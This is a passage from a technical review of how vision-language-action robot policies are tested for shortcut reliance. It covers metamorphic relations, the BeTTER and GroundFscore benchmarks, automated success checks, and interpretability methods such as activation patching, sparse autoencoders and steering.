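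They also ran the end-state check on every follow-up and counted a failure whenever the check failed or the policy broke the relation. They used three values of δ.

| Tolerance δ | Only the end-state check | Only the relation | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m (strict) | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 | 7,822 |
| 0.2 m (medium) | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 | 6,286 |
| 0.3 m (loose) | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 | 5,177 |

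(For the loose tolerance, the paper prints 8882 failures caught only by the relation, but its total implies 882.)

In every row, 4,295 of the 9,320 follow-ups (46%) failed the end-state check. The policies broke a relation in 77% of follow-ups at the strict tolerance, 48% at the medium one and 25% at the loose one. We can learn little about the policies from these shares because the researchers set the tolerances near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances they had measured. About 80%, 50% and 20% of any set of distances lie above those percentiles.

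The counts are more useful for checking whether a broken relation goes with a failed task. At the strict tolerance, 51% of the follow-ups that broke a relation also failed the end-state check, compared with 30% of those that kept it. At the loose tolerance, the figures are 62% and 41%. A broken relation is therefore a fairly weak sign of task failure. The negated instructions, a fifth of all follow-ups, make the comparison less reliable. A robot that obeys "Don't pick the apple" fails the ordinary check for picking up an apple, and the paper does not state whether the researchers reversed the check in these cases.

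Another problem is that two runs of an identical scene can differ, because some VLAs, including π0, produce each action by refining random noise. The researchers fixed the random seed that sets up the scene and intended the tolerance δ to absorb the remaining variation, but they report no reruns of unchanged cases. If two runs of the same scene differed by more than 10 cm in 40% of pairs, about 40% of harmless changes would appear to break a strict relation. Keeping only successful runs as source cases can also mislead. If a policy succeeds at a scene in 60% of attempts by chance, it will fail about 40% of reruns even if nothing changes. Some of the 4,295 failures may be of this kind.

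Reruns would settle both points. A tester could run each source case several times unchanged, set δ at the distance that only 5% of pairs of these runs exceed, and compare success after a change with success on the reruns. The whole study took about 61 hours of computing on GPUs, so a few reruns per case would be practical in simulation.

A change in behaviour that exceeds chance may still not be a fault. The extra-object relation had the highest violation rate in 14 of the 20 combinations of policy and task at the loose tolerance. But the researchers placed the extra object only 10 cm from the target, and approaching an apple differently can be sensible when something stands next to it. They describe violations as potential faults, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

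The relations did add information that the end-state check lacks. Two experts watched paired videos of 192 sampled failures and described what had gone wrong. Failures that only the end-state check caught were mostly incomplete tasks or steps in the wrong order. Runs that broke a relation often had collisions, jerky corrections and needlessly long paths, even when they ended well.

For contact tasks, the method needs finer measurements. The strict tolerance of 10 cm is fifty times the 2 mm clearance of the window units that Jin and colleagues studied, and a gripper's path does not show how hard it pushes. A tester could record forces instead, but would have to state how the force should change when, for example, friction rises, and experts often cannot. When they cannot, the tester can change the friction and count how often the peg still goes in, without predicting the motion.

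### Shortcuts in existing VLAs

These relations apply to any task, so they don't target any particular shortcut. Other researchers start from a suspected shortcut and build a scene in which it gives the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues did this with camera angles they had planted in the training data. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) introduces BeTTER, a benchmark of ten tasks and 60 variations, and uses it to test three VLAs for shortcuts learned from ordinary regularities in demonstrations. The same three models score between 96.9% and 98.9% on LIBERO.

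In one task, the robot has to grasp one of two objects, one red and one blue, placed one above the other. The instruction names the object by position or by colour. In training, "red" went with a downward movement, but in the test the red object was at the top. The researchers kept every object where the robot had learned to reach it, so an unfamiliar movement could not explain a failure. The table shows how often each model grasped the right object, in percent. A random choice would score 50.

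| Model | "top" | "bottom" | "red" | "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65 | 50 | 70 | 35 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Being-H0.5 | 100 | 30 | 95 | 45 |

GR00T-N1.6 got every position instruction right and almost every colour instruction wrong. A policy that ignored the instruction would grasp the same object for "red" as for "blue" and be right about one of them, so it could not produce this result. The result fits a policy that has learned to move down on "red" and up on "blue" without checking where the colours are. Such a policy would also score 100% on "top" and "bottom", because it can link those words to movements too. GR00T-N1.6's perfect score on position instructions is therefore no evidence that it looks at the scene.

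Being-H0.5 tended to grasp the upper object whatever the instruction. π0.5 performed close to chance and often stopped early. The researchers hypothesize that "red" biased it downwards while the image biased it upwards, and that the two effects cancelled out.

Two further tests concern the order of steps. In training, the robot packed a burger and then fries, or a burger and then a drink. When told to pack fries and then a drink, all three models tended to reach for the burger first. Success fell from 40–75% on the trained sequences to 15% for GR00T-N1.6, 5% for π0.5 and 0% for Being-H0.5. The second test began with one burger on the table. Training episodes had always begun with two, so a single remaining burger meant that the first step was over. In the test, the models skipped the burger and went for the fries.

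The researchers repeated this kind of test on a physical arm with π0.5, which they had fine-tuned on 100 demonstrations with a lemon, a mangosteen and two other objects. When they moved a target to a new place, the arm ignored it and grasped at a position where a distractor had stood in training. They then returned the objects to known places and told the robot to put all the fruits into the basket. Each fruit could be on the table, already in the basket, or missing. With the mangosteen missing, the arm packed the lemon and then closed its gripper on air where the mangosteen should have been. With the lemon already in the basket, the arm often froze, although the mangosteen was still on the table. The image showed a half-finished task, but the arm was in its starting position, and in training nothing had ever been packed when the arm was there.

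These results come from one model trained on 25 demonstrations of each of four set-ups, and more varied demonstrations might have given different results. The researchers also warn against reading much into a robot's behaviour when the only object it was told to fetch is absent, because the instruction then makes no sense. They blame the compression of large models to a size that can control a robot in real time, but behaviour alone cannot show whether this is the cause.

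### GroundFscore, and whether more demonstrations help

A test that only checks whether a robot ignores irrelevant changes has a loophole, because a policy that ignores everything passes it. Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, close the loophole with GroundFscore, which combines two kinds of edit to the policy's input. A null edit, such as a stray object outside the gripper's path, should leave the action as it was. A causal edit, such as naming a different object, should change the action by a known amount. The score has two parts:

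R = average over null edits of ‖π(e(o)) − π(o)‖ / ‖a\*‖,

S = average over causal edits of ⟨π(e(o)) − π(o), Δa\*⟩ / ‖Δa\*‖².

Here o is the original input, e(o) the edited one, π the policy, a\* the expert's action for the original input, and Δa\* the change in the expert's action that the edit calls for. R measures how much the policy moves when it should not. The angle brackets pick out the part of the policy's response that goes in the required direction, so S is the fraction of the required change that the policy makes. Both are cut off at 0 and 1 and combined into

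GF = 2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R).

For the peg policy, suppose the expert's action is a 10 cm movement, the null edit shifts the mark by 10 cm, and the causal edit shifts the hole by 10 cm. The null edit then moves the policy's aim by 10(1 − w) cm and the causal edit moves it by 10w cm, so R = 1 − w, S = w, and the score is exactly w. A policy that always goes to the same spot has R = 0 but also S = 0, so it scores zero, as does a policy that follows only the mark. If the null edit shifts the mark by only 1 cm, however, a policy with w = 0.5 scores 0.66 instead of 0.5, so scores are comparable only if they come from the same edits.

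Liu and colleagues compute the score for three families of shortcut. In the first, an object close to the camera on the robot's wrist diverts the gripper from the instructed target. In the second, a noun triggers the action it always went with in training, so a robot told to push a bowl picks it up. In the third, the robot lifts its gripper every time it closes, even if it has closed on nothing. They used 100 held-out observations and gave the policy the same random noise before and after each edit, so that random variation could not count as a response. The study of metamorphic relations lacked this control.

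They tested π0.5 on a physical robot that had to put a named object into a named container, in 50 fixed layouts drawn from 100 items. After ordinary fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 42% of layouts. In separate trials, it went for a distractor near the wrist camera 68% of the time and lifted its gripper after an empty grasp 82% of the time. Its scores for the three families were 0.28, 0.24 and 0.19.

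PerturBot changes the training data. It adds distractors to wrist-camera images, away from the gripper's path, and replaces brief instructions with captions that describe the relevant object and action in detail. It also adds segments of random motion and failed attempts, labelled with what the robot actually did. Success rose to 84% and the three scores to 0.62, 0.57 and 0.53, while the two kinds of error fell to 20% and 24%. With 50 layouts per policy, the success rates are uncertain by 10 to 14 points either way, but the increase in success is much larger.

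Removing the wrist camera altogether shows why the score needs both kinds of edit. Without it, the policy went for the distractor in only 12% of trials, the lowest rate of all. But it also selected the instructed object in only 48% of trials, down from 88%, and its overall success fell to 26%.

Liu and colleagues then varied the number of demonstrations from 125 to 1,000 and kept the number of training steps fixed. The scores below are averages over the three families, and the other figures are percentages.

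| Demonstrations | Ordinary: success | Ordinary: score | Ordinary: lifts after empty grasp | PerturBot: success | PerturBot: score | PerturBot: lifts after empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 30 | 0.21 | 86 | 48 | 0.36 | 46 |
| 250 | 36 | 0.23 | 84 | 66 | 0.47 | 34 |
| 500 | 42 | 0.24 | 82 | 84 | 0.57 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 0.25 | 80 | 96 | 0.66 | 18 |

Training on eight times as many ordinary demonstrations raised success by 18 points but barely reduced the policy's use of shortcuts. The researchers explain this with the quantity I(d; e | s), the information that the proper evidence e adds about a decision d when the shortcut cue s is already given. If every demonstration lifts after the gripper closes, seeing that the gripper is empty does not help predict the next action. More demonstrations of the same kind keep that quantity at zero. The experiment covers one model and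 one kind of task, so it does not show how demonstrations from many different sites and operators would compare.

The researchers also checked whether the score predicts real failures. Across 36 trained policies, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with a low failure rate in trials aimed at the shortcuts, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success. This is good evidence that the score measures the shortcuts it was built around. But because the trials were designed for those same shortcuts, the correlation does not show that the score would predict other kinds of failure.

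GroundFscore also needs a few reference actions, which are hard to supply for tasks without a reference solution. For every causal edit, an expert has to record the right action in both the original and the changed situation. The expert doesn't have to explain the actions, which helps when the skill is hard to put into words. But if a peg jams and the expert pulls it back, a policy that pivots it free instead will score badly, although both methods may work.

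### Automatically generated checks

Tests like these need a verdict for every run, and writing a check for each task by hand is slow. Two recent systems generate the verdicts automatically. In MANGO, which Valle and colleagues use to split instructions into steps, language models write the checks. One model proposes reusable steps, such as open, pick and place, along with a check for each step built from the simulator's functions. Other models criticise the proposals, and one more model accepts them or sends them back. For storing a bottle in a fridge, the resulting check requires that the fridge is open and the bottle is grasped, in either order, then that the bottle is inside, and finally that the door is closed.

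On the simulated LIBERO tasks, MANGO's verdicts matched the hand-written end-state checks in 782 of 790 runs. Agreement was less reliable on household tasks with a humanoid robot. In one of these tasks, MANGO agreed with the benchmark in only half of 98 runs and passed 48 that the benchmark had failed. These figures cover only the generated checks that ran, which were 79% for LIBERO and 93% for the humanoid.

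The reference for these figures is also imperfect. The comparison counts a step-by-step check as mistaken if it rejects a run in which the closing door knocked the object into the cabinet. The approach also assumes a clear instruction, an exact simulator state and correct simulator functions. The researchers found errors in two of those functions and had to fix them and repeat their experiments. For an insertion task, someone, or some model, also has to know the steps. A check that required a robot to align a peg before releasing it would have failed the agent in the DeepMind experiment that dropped its peg repeatedly until it landed the right way round.

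A check based on video needs no access to the simulator's state. In *VISOR*, Saurabh, Valle and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1,032 videos of simulated robots, half of them successes, and asked whether each task had succeeded. When GPT-4.1 reported success, it was right in 78% to 98% of cases, depending on the task, but it recognised only 25% to 75% of the real successes. Gemini recognised 65% to 87% of them, but its reports of success were right in only 56% to 78% of cases. The models counted as successes some runs in which the arm almost finished the task, and one in which it fetched a Coca-Cola can instead of a Pepsi. When asked to grade how well the robot had worked, they matched the human grade less than half the time.

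Errors of this size can hide a shortcut. For picking up objects, Gemini's figures imply that it judged 84% of real successes and about 54% of failures to be successes. If moving a cue cut a policy's true success rate from 80% to 40%, the rate Gemini reported would fall only from about 78% to 66%. The models' confidence did not help to find the errors. Both were almost certain of their answers, right or wrong, and the correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.31 at best. Both models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but video does not show how hard a peg presses against the rim of a hole.

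### Whether behavioural tests are enough

There is a strong case for judging a controller by its behaviour alone. Changing things that should not matter and counting successes measures soundness directly, without access to the network. If a robot succeeds under every condition it will meet, its operator has little practical use for an account of its reasons. The results can also be easier to interpret, as GR00T-N1.6's 5% on colour instructions is clearer than any heatmap in the earlier studies.

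Testers can vary only the factors they think of. Liu and colleagues named three shortcuts, built a score around them and removed them through training, but the score would not detect a fourth. Testing each factor separately can also miss a shortcut that depends on several at once. Twenty factors with two values each give about a million combinations. At 22 seconds per run, the time π0 took in the metamorphic study, testing them all would take 267 days on one machine. Testing every pair of factors would take less than five hours, even with a separate run for each pair of values, but could miss shortcuts that depend on three or more factors.

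One way to weaken the objection is to search the training data for regularities instead of relying on imagination. All three of Liu and colleagues' shortcuts come from things that never varied in the demonstrations. If the recordings contain named variables, a program can list every pair that always changed together, including pairs no expert would have suspected. In Pong, it could have listed the ball and the opponent's paddle. Camera images do not come with named variables, so the list will be incomplete, but making it does not require anyone to know how to do the task.

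A tester can also change starting positions, speeds, materials and lighting at random, without any hypothesis, which may disrupt a shortcut that nobody suspects. A drop in success doesn't reveal its cause, so the tester then has to vary one factor at a time to find it, which is slower but possible. Success may also drop simply because some of the changed tasks are harder. Comparing the policy with a person steering the same arm, or with a policy trained on more varied data, would help distinguish the two explanations.

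Neither practice helps when a condition stays the same in both training and tests. For example, the policy that always tilts the peg after two seconds will tilt too early if the arm starts higher, because contact comes later. A tester would see these failures only if the tests varied the starting height, for whatever reason.

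## Intervening inside the network

A policy that tilts the peg two seconds into every attempt must contain some internal quantity that tracks the time since the start. An evaluator who found that quantity and saw that the tilt depended on it could suspect the policy of relying on timing even before anyone thought to vary the starting height. Researchers therefore examine the network as well as the policy's behaviour to find the cues it uses.

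### Reading and changing activations

Most VLAs use transformers, networks that treat their input as a sequence of tokens. Some tokens stand for patches of the camera image, some for words of the instruction and some for the upcoming actions. Each token has a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, called its activations. Each layer of the network adds to these numbers, and the running total passed from layer to layer is the residual stream. In several VLAs, including π0.5, a vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller network, the action expert, uses the results to produce movements.

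The simplest way to study activations is probing, in which a researcher trains a small model, usually a linear one, to predict something from the activations, such as the position of the mark. If the predictions hold up on new data, the activations contain that information, but the policy may not use it. For example, if the camera captures both the hole and the mark, a probe may find the mark's position in the activations of a policy that follows only the hole. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained probes on five VLAs. The probes identified the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy, yet the instruction often had little effect on the robot. When told not to do a task, π0.5 completed it in 29 of 30 episodes.

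Activation patching tests whether the policy uses the information. A researcher runs the network on a clean input and on a corrupted one, saves the activations from both runs, and then repeats the corrupted run with the clean activations at one layer ℓ. The effect of that layer is

M(corrupted run with clean activations at ℓ) − M(corrupted run),

where M is a number computed from the output, such as the error in the predicted action. Suppose the hole and mark are both at 10 cm on the clean plate, and the mark is at 13 cm on the corrupted one. A policy that weighs them equally aims at 11.5 cm on the corrupted plate. If the clean activations at one layer bring the aim back to 10 cm, the mark's influence passes through that layer.

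Patching needs a separate run for every layer. Attribution patching approximates the results for all layers with two runs and one backward calculation, by multiplying the difference between clean and corrupted activations by the gradient of M. It can fail badly when the network responds in jumps. Suppose a policy tilts the peg only when an internal force signal exceeds 5, and the signal is 8 in the clean run and 2 in the corrupted one. Patching the clean signal into the corrupted run restores the tilt. But a slight change in the signal at 2 does nothing, so the gradient is zero and attribution patching estimates an effect of (8 − 2) × 0 = 0.

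Steering changes activations while the robot works, to push its behaviour in a chosen direction without retraining. To steer one aspect of behaviour, a researcher has to know which activations to change, and a single activation rarely has a single meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to get around this. It rewrites a token's activations h as a longer list z of features, almost all of them zero, and then reconstructs h from z:

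z = TopK(W(h − b)), ĥ = Wᵀz + b.

W is a matrix of learned weights, b a learned offset, and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. For π0.5's action expert, Grant and colleagues used lists of 1,024 activations, four or eight times as many features, and k = 64. They trained the SAE to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + (1/32) · ‖(h − ĥ) − Wᵀz′‖².

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, z′ holds the 512 largest values among features that have stopped activating, so those features learn to reconstruct what the others miss. Neither term rewards features that people can understand, but researchers hope that sparsity produces them.

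To test a feature, a researcher multiplies its value by a factor α, which gives a new list z*, and adds only the resulting difference, Wᵀ(z* − z), to the activations. This leaves whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct unchanged. Setting α to 0 removes the feature, and a value above 1 amplifies it.

### Why robots are harder to study than language models

Researchers developed these tools mainly on language models, where they can name a feature by the words it makes more likely or the passages that activate it, and check an edit by reading the next few words. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) explains why neither step carries over to robots. A robot policy outputs motor commands, which don't have dictionary meanings. A changed command may be noise or may decide the outcome, and researchers can only tell which by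 running a full episode, in which the robot responds to the effects of its own actions.

Those episodes take a lot of computing. Grant and colleagues ran more than 420,000 of them and used about 10,000 hours on high-end GPUs. On a real robot, a badly chosen edit can also cause large, sudden movements, so Jin and colleagues restricted the edit strengths they tried on hardware.

Running episodes is necessary because small internal errors can have large effects. At one layer of OpenVLA, Jin and colleagues' SAE reproduced 99.9% of the variance in the activations, but replacing the activations with this reconstruction cut the success rate from 68% to 0%. OpenVLA writes each action as seven numbers in sequence and picks each from 256 steps, so a slight error can make it pick the wrong step and affect the numbers that follow. π0.5 produces continuous movements, and its success stayed above 95% at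 every layer Jin and colleagues tested. But when Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's activations over the 50 upcoming actions before applying the SAE, success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the reconstruction still captured over 95% of the variance.

### Steering speed and height

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, avoided SAEs because these need a lot of training data. Each transformer layer includes a feed-forward part whose output is a weighted sum,

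FFN(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) wᵢ.

The vectors wᵢ are fixed, while the weights fᵢ(x) depend on the input x. Since the vectors lie in the same space as the network's final output, researchers can calculate which words each vector makes most likely. They called a vector meaningful if at least four of its top 30 words or word fragments followed a common pattern. By that standard, about as many vectors were meaningful in π0 as in the vision-language model it came from, so training on robot actions had not erased the earlier model's organisation.

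To steer a policy, researchers selected 10 or 20 vectors whose top words related to an idea such as "fast" and set their weights to a constant. In simulation with OpenVLA, the gripper moved 27.7% farther on average with "fast" vectors than with "slow" ones.

They then steered π0-FAST on a real arm. They had trained it on 75 demonstrations of moving a toy penguin at varying heights and 120 of moving a toy seal at varying speeds, without mentioning height or speed in the instructions. Over ten trials per condition, the "low" vectors produced the lowest paths and the "slow" vectors the slowest movements. The "high" and "fast" vectors had little effect, perhaps because the unsteered policy already moved high and fast. Randomly selected vectors also had little effect, and adding the corresponding word to the instruction worked less well than steering. In the speed comparison, the arm always executed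 the unsteered action, and the researchers compared it with the action each steered version would have taken, so the speed result covers single actions rather than whole steered episodes.

Vectors grouped by words can also combine different behaviours, such as "slow and careful" and "slow and stuck", an example from Häon and colleagues. They also found that a vector's meaning can shift between models and tasks. Holding a vector's weight constant shows how the vector can affect the robot, but not what it contributes when the policy runs unaided. Height and speed also reveal little about whether a peg policy follows the hole.

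### Replaying one task's activations in another scene

Grant and colleagues addressed a question closer to soundness, whether a VLA that picks up an object locates it in the image or repeats a movement to the place where the object stood in training. They argue that steering one feature cannot tell these two possibilities apart, because the object and its training location always varied together.

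In one experiment, researchers recorded π0.5's activations while it successfully did task A in scene A. They then gave it scene B and the instruction for task B, and at every step overwrote the activations in the last two layers of the action expert with the recorded ones. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the robot's actions were closer in direction to those of task A than to those of task B. Random activations of the same magnitude gave rates near 50%, as expected by chance. With the recorded activations, the robot completed task B in only 2.6% of episodes.

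The researchers repeated the test on a UR10e arm, using π0.5 fine-tuned on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. They tested two tasks, stacking two blocks and putting a plush toy in a bowl. The table shows how often the arm performed the task from the recording instead of the instructed one.

| Activations in the last two layers | Recording of blocks, told to move the toy | Recording of the toy, told to stack blocks |
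|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| Unchanged | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random, same magnitude | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight unsuccessful trials the arm also reached for the toy first but failed to grasp it. When the researchers moved the recorded object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials and closed its gripper on air or on whatever block was there. They conclude that VLAs learn movements tied to positions in the workspace, and that this explains why small changes in a scene make them fail.

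The experiment does not support that much. π0.5 generates an action by starting from random noise and adding a correction that the network computes. If the correction comes from the recording, the action is

a_A + (ε_B − ε_A),

where a_A is the recorded action and ε_A and ε_B are the random noise in the two runs. Nothing in this expression depends on scene B. Grant and colleagues derive it themselves, and when they reused the recorded noise in simulation, the network reproduced the recorded action exactly. Overwriting the last two layers therefore amounts to playing back a recording. A peg policy that follows only the hole, with its activations recorded at 10 cm, would also bring the peg down at 10 cm on a plate whose hole is at 15 cm, although its reasons are sound. Without the injected activations, the UR10e policy did reach for the moved object. The researchers accordingly attribute the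 fixed position to the injected activations in that test, which leaves little direct evidence that the policy has it when running normally.

The high rates also depend on the measure used. For GR00T N1.5, the rate was 57.0% when comparing the direction of the actions and 6.7% when comparing gripper velocity. For π0.5, a control with shuffled activations still counted as following task A in 70% to 83% of episodes.

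Their experiment on goals is more informative because the robot's movement still depends on the scene. When they replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, π0.5 completed the intended task in 12 of 150 episodes, compared with 139 with the true instruction. They then kept the filler but patched in activations from runs with the true instruction, only at the positions of the instruction's tokens in the vision-language model. With this change, π0.5 succeeded in 137 of 150 episodes. Adding one fixed direction at an early layer produced 113 successes, compared with 6 for a random direction of the same size and 2 for another task's direction. The robot still had to find the objects in the image, so these activations carry the goal. Similar edits worked on three other VLAs but not on OpenVLA-OFT. The researchers note that the edit supplies a goal the policy could already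 pursue in that scene, and they did not test it against a conflicting instruction.

### Tying features to events in the motion

A robot's features have no words attached to them, so Jin and colleagues link them to moments in the robot's movement. A program reduces each recorded gripper path to the fewest points that, joined by straight lines, reproduce it within a set error. These points tend to fall at events such as a grasp or a release. A second program groups similar points within each task by camera image, robot state and progress through the episode, and drops groups that occur in fewer than half the episodes. The researchers then rank every SAE feature by how sharply its value spikes, rises or falls at these events.

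To test the ranking, they removed the top-ranked features one at a time and ran the robot in simulation. For comparison, they removed the features with the highest average value around events, those with the highest average over the whole task, and randomly chosen features. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the removed features.

| Policy and location | No edit | Changes at events | High around events | High throughout | Random |
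|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0 | 48.8 | 63.8 | 63.5 | 68.7 |
| π0.5 vision-language model, layer 11 | 96.8 | 94.2 | 94.7 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 73.0 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 89.3 |

In OpenVLA, the features that change at events mattered most, so looking at events helped to find the important features. In π0.5's vision-language model, no single feature mattered much. In its action expert, removing almost any highly active feature stopped the robot from working, so a failure there reveals little about what the removed feature does. In both OpenVLA and the action expert, removing features selected for one task harmed other tasks about as much, which suggests that these features serve movements common to many tasks.

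Success rates can miss subtler effects. Amplifying one feature of the action expert made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher, and amplifying another raised the lift by 7.2 cm, with every trial successful. The first feature came from the random sample rather than the ranking. On a real arm told to approach red or yellow chips, scaling features in the expert's last layer changed how close the gripper came to the right colour, but did not reliably control which colour it approached.

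Jin and colleagues say that choosing a feature and a strength for a desired change is still an open problem. For OpenVLA, a vision-language model labelled the groups of events with phrases and phases such as approach or release, but the meaning of individual features remains unclear. The method also finds only events that show in the gripper's path, so it may miss a slipping object or the rise in force when a peg jams. They leave contact and force to future work.

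### Following the instruction through the action expert

Patching can also show where in the network an instruction influences a movement. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (October 2026) used it on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, with 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations. They altered the instruction in five ways: a synonym, a more general word ("fruit" for "apple"), a reversed direction ("right" for "left"), an object that appears nowhere in the benchmark, and no instruction at all. Their measure, M, was the error between the predicted action and the demonstrated one.

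Both models responded strongly to reversed directions and to a missing instruction. In GR00T the effect was concentrated in the early layers, while in π0.5 it was spread over the earliest and some later ones. Naming an absent object had little effect on either model, and in GR00T the effect was about the same as that of using a synonym.

The researchers note that their measurements show influence, not correct interpretation. Because they compared every prediction with the original demonstration, a policy that correctly turns right when the altered instruction says "right" incurs an error, as does one whose predictions the altered word merely disrupts. The correct response is clearest for the synonym, where the policy should act as it did before, as in the metamorphic relation for synonyms. No robot moved in the study, so it is unknown how these effects would add up over an episode.

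The study also shows that attribution patching, which approximates real patching with less compute, can be unreliable. Across the tested layers and alterations, the two methods agreed closely for GR00T (a correlation of 0.946) but hardly at all for π0.5 (0.089). For reversed directions in π0.5, they gave effects of opposite sign. An evaluator would need to do some real patching to know whether the approximation could be trusted in a given case.

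### Tracing a shortcut into the action

In *When Listening Becomes Easier* (October 2026), Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues traced how a known shortcut reaches the robot's action. They used a smaller version of Kim and colleagues' camera-angle test, swapping the viewpoints of two LIBERO tasks after training. Their shortcut rate is the share of swapped episodes in which the gripper first closes nearer to the wrong bowl.

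They propose a measure called the action margin that predicts this rate without running the robot. For each training pairing of task and viewpoint, they average the activations of the action tokens in the last layer. This gives one reference point with the instructed task, c_task, and one with the misleading viewpoint, c_cue. The margin for a swapped scene x with activations h(x) is

m(x) = ( ‖h(x) − c_task‖ − ‖h(x) − c_cue‖ ) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖.

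The margin runs from −1, when the activations match the instructed task, to +1, when they match the viewpoint. In the peg example, training scenes have the hole and mark both at 0 cm or both at 10 cm, and the test scene has the hole at 0 cm and the mark at 10 cm. If the activation is the policy's aim, its value in the test scene is 10(1 − w) cm, where w is the weight on the hole, and the margin is 1 − 2w. A policy that follows only the hole (w = 1) scores −1, and one that follows only the mark (w = 0) scores +1.

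Gerigk and colleagues calculated the margin for seven VLA variants at three sizes of viewpoint difference. Ranking the 21 combinations by margin gave nearly the same order as ranking them by shortcut rate (Kendall's τ = 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). Variants trained on the same data differed widely, so the demonstrations alone do not determine whether a policy takes a shortcut.

To find the route, they blocked the action tokens from using one source of information, such as the images or the instruction, at one layer at a time, and measured the change in the margin. In all the models they analysed this way, images pushed the activations towards the misleading viewpoint in early layers. In SmolVLA, a small VLA that never took the shortcut in this test, the instruction pushed the activations back in later layers. In models prone to the shortcut, this correction was weak or went the wrong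 way.

The finding suggested a remedy called task scrubbing. During training, a small classifier is trained to identify the task from the image tokens, and the algorithm adjusts the visual part of the network to make the classifier fail. The visual signal for the task keeps shifting, so the instruction becomes the more stable cue. The comparison also included models trained with a penalty on attention, the mechanism by which action tokens take information from image tokens. All figures are percentages averaged over three training runs.

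| Policy | Training | Success, training views | Success, swapped views | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Ordinary | 70 | 0 | 99 |
| π0 | Attention penalty | 57 | 3 | 68 |
| π0 | Task scrubbing | 69 | 48 | 0 |
| π0.5 | Ordinary | 66 | 0 | 100 |
| π0.5 | Attention penalty | 50 | 0 | 79 |
| π0.5 | Task scrubbing | 45 | 28 | 28 |

Scrubbing removed the shortcut from π0, but it worked in only two of three runs for π0.5. In the third run, the shortcut rate stayed at about 90%. On a real two-armed robot that had to place a cup, scrubbing raised one SmolVLA variant's success rate from 0% to 100% when the cup's colour and the background both pointed to the wrong task.

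Probes trained after scrubbing could still identify the task from the image tokens, but the policy relied on that information much less. Probing cannot detect this change in reliance.

The attention penalty exposed a weakness in another internal measure, the language share. This compares how far the activations move when only the instruction changes with how far they move when only the view changes. For the peg policy, with the hole in the role of the instruction, the corresponding number would be w. The penalty raised the language share above 90% in every model, yet π0 and π0.5 still followed the viewpoint in most swapped episodes, so an evaluator using the language share alone would have passed both. The action margin performed well on ordinarily trained models, but it would also need checking against behaviour before anyone used it on models trained to score well on it.

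Computing the margin also requires scenes in which the cue and the task disagree, so someone must already suspect that the controller relies on the cue. Gerigk and colleagues tested only pairs of tasks. Their measure allows a behavioural test using images and instructions, without running episodes, and it indicates where in the network the cue takes effect.

### From internal causes to sound reasons

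Interventions are better evidence of dependence than the attribution scores discussed earlier, because they change the computation and measure the effect. The evidence is strongest when a control of equal size has no effect, as with the random direction and the other task's direction in the goal experiment. Even then, an intervention can put the network into a state it never enters by itself. At one of the layers that Grant and colleagues overwrote, only 0.4% of the injected activations lay within the range that covers 95% of natural ones. Random activations were at least as far outside that range and did not produce the recorded task, so distance alone does not explain the result. But behaviour in such a state is still an uncertain guide to how the network behaves in ordinary states.

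Suppose an evaluator finds a feature that tracks the mark, removes that feature, and sees the policy aim at the hole instead. The mark was influencing the action, which we already know is a fault. Now suppose the feature rises with sideways force just before the policy tilts the peg, and removing it prevents the tilt. The evidence that the feature causes the action is just as strong, but perhaps nobody knows whether tilting at that force is a good idea. The evaluator again has to compare how often the peg goes in with and without the feature as friction and clearance vary. Access to the network helps by suggesting what to vary, which is useful when no person would have thought of it.

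Finding such a feature is harder if it has no name. The methods here all label features with concepts that people already have. Häon and colleagues used words, Grant and colleagues used a list of 79 concepts for motions, objects and spatial relations, and Jin and colleagues used the phases of a manipulation task. A policy that frees a jammed peg might combine tilt, force and the last half second of contact into one feature that has no name. In a search by vocabulary, that feature would look meaningless or get the nearest available label, such as "release". The named features would then make the policy's reasons look more familiar than they are.

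An evaluator could describe a feature without naming it, by stating when it is active and what happens when it is changed. For example, a feature's activity might rise when the sideways force has grown for half a second without movement, and amplifying it might make the arm retreat by 3 mm. An installer who could never have put the rule into words might recognise it from this description. But the description requires recordings of the relevant quantities, including force, and a policy that represents the rule in a single feature. Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task they tried, depending on the model, which suggests that networks often spread a concept over several features.

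Most of the evidence comes from picking up, moving and placing objects, and nobody has yet shown that this works for a contact-rich skill. Grant and colleagues included a simulated two-armed insertion task, using a policy that takes no instructions. Masking the part of the image where most of the manipulation happens cut the policy's success from 78% to 20%, but a policy that follows the hole and one that follows a mark would both fail in this way.

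## Controllers written as rules or concepts, and the problem of harder tasks

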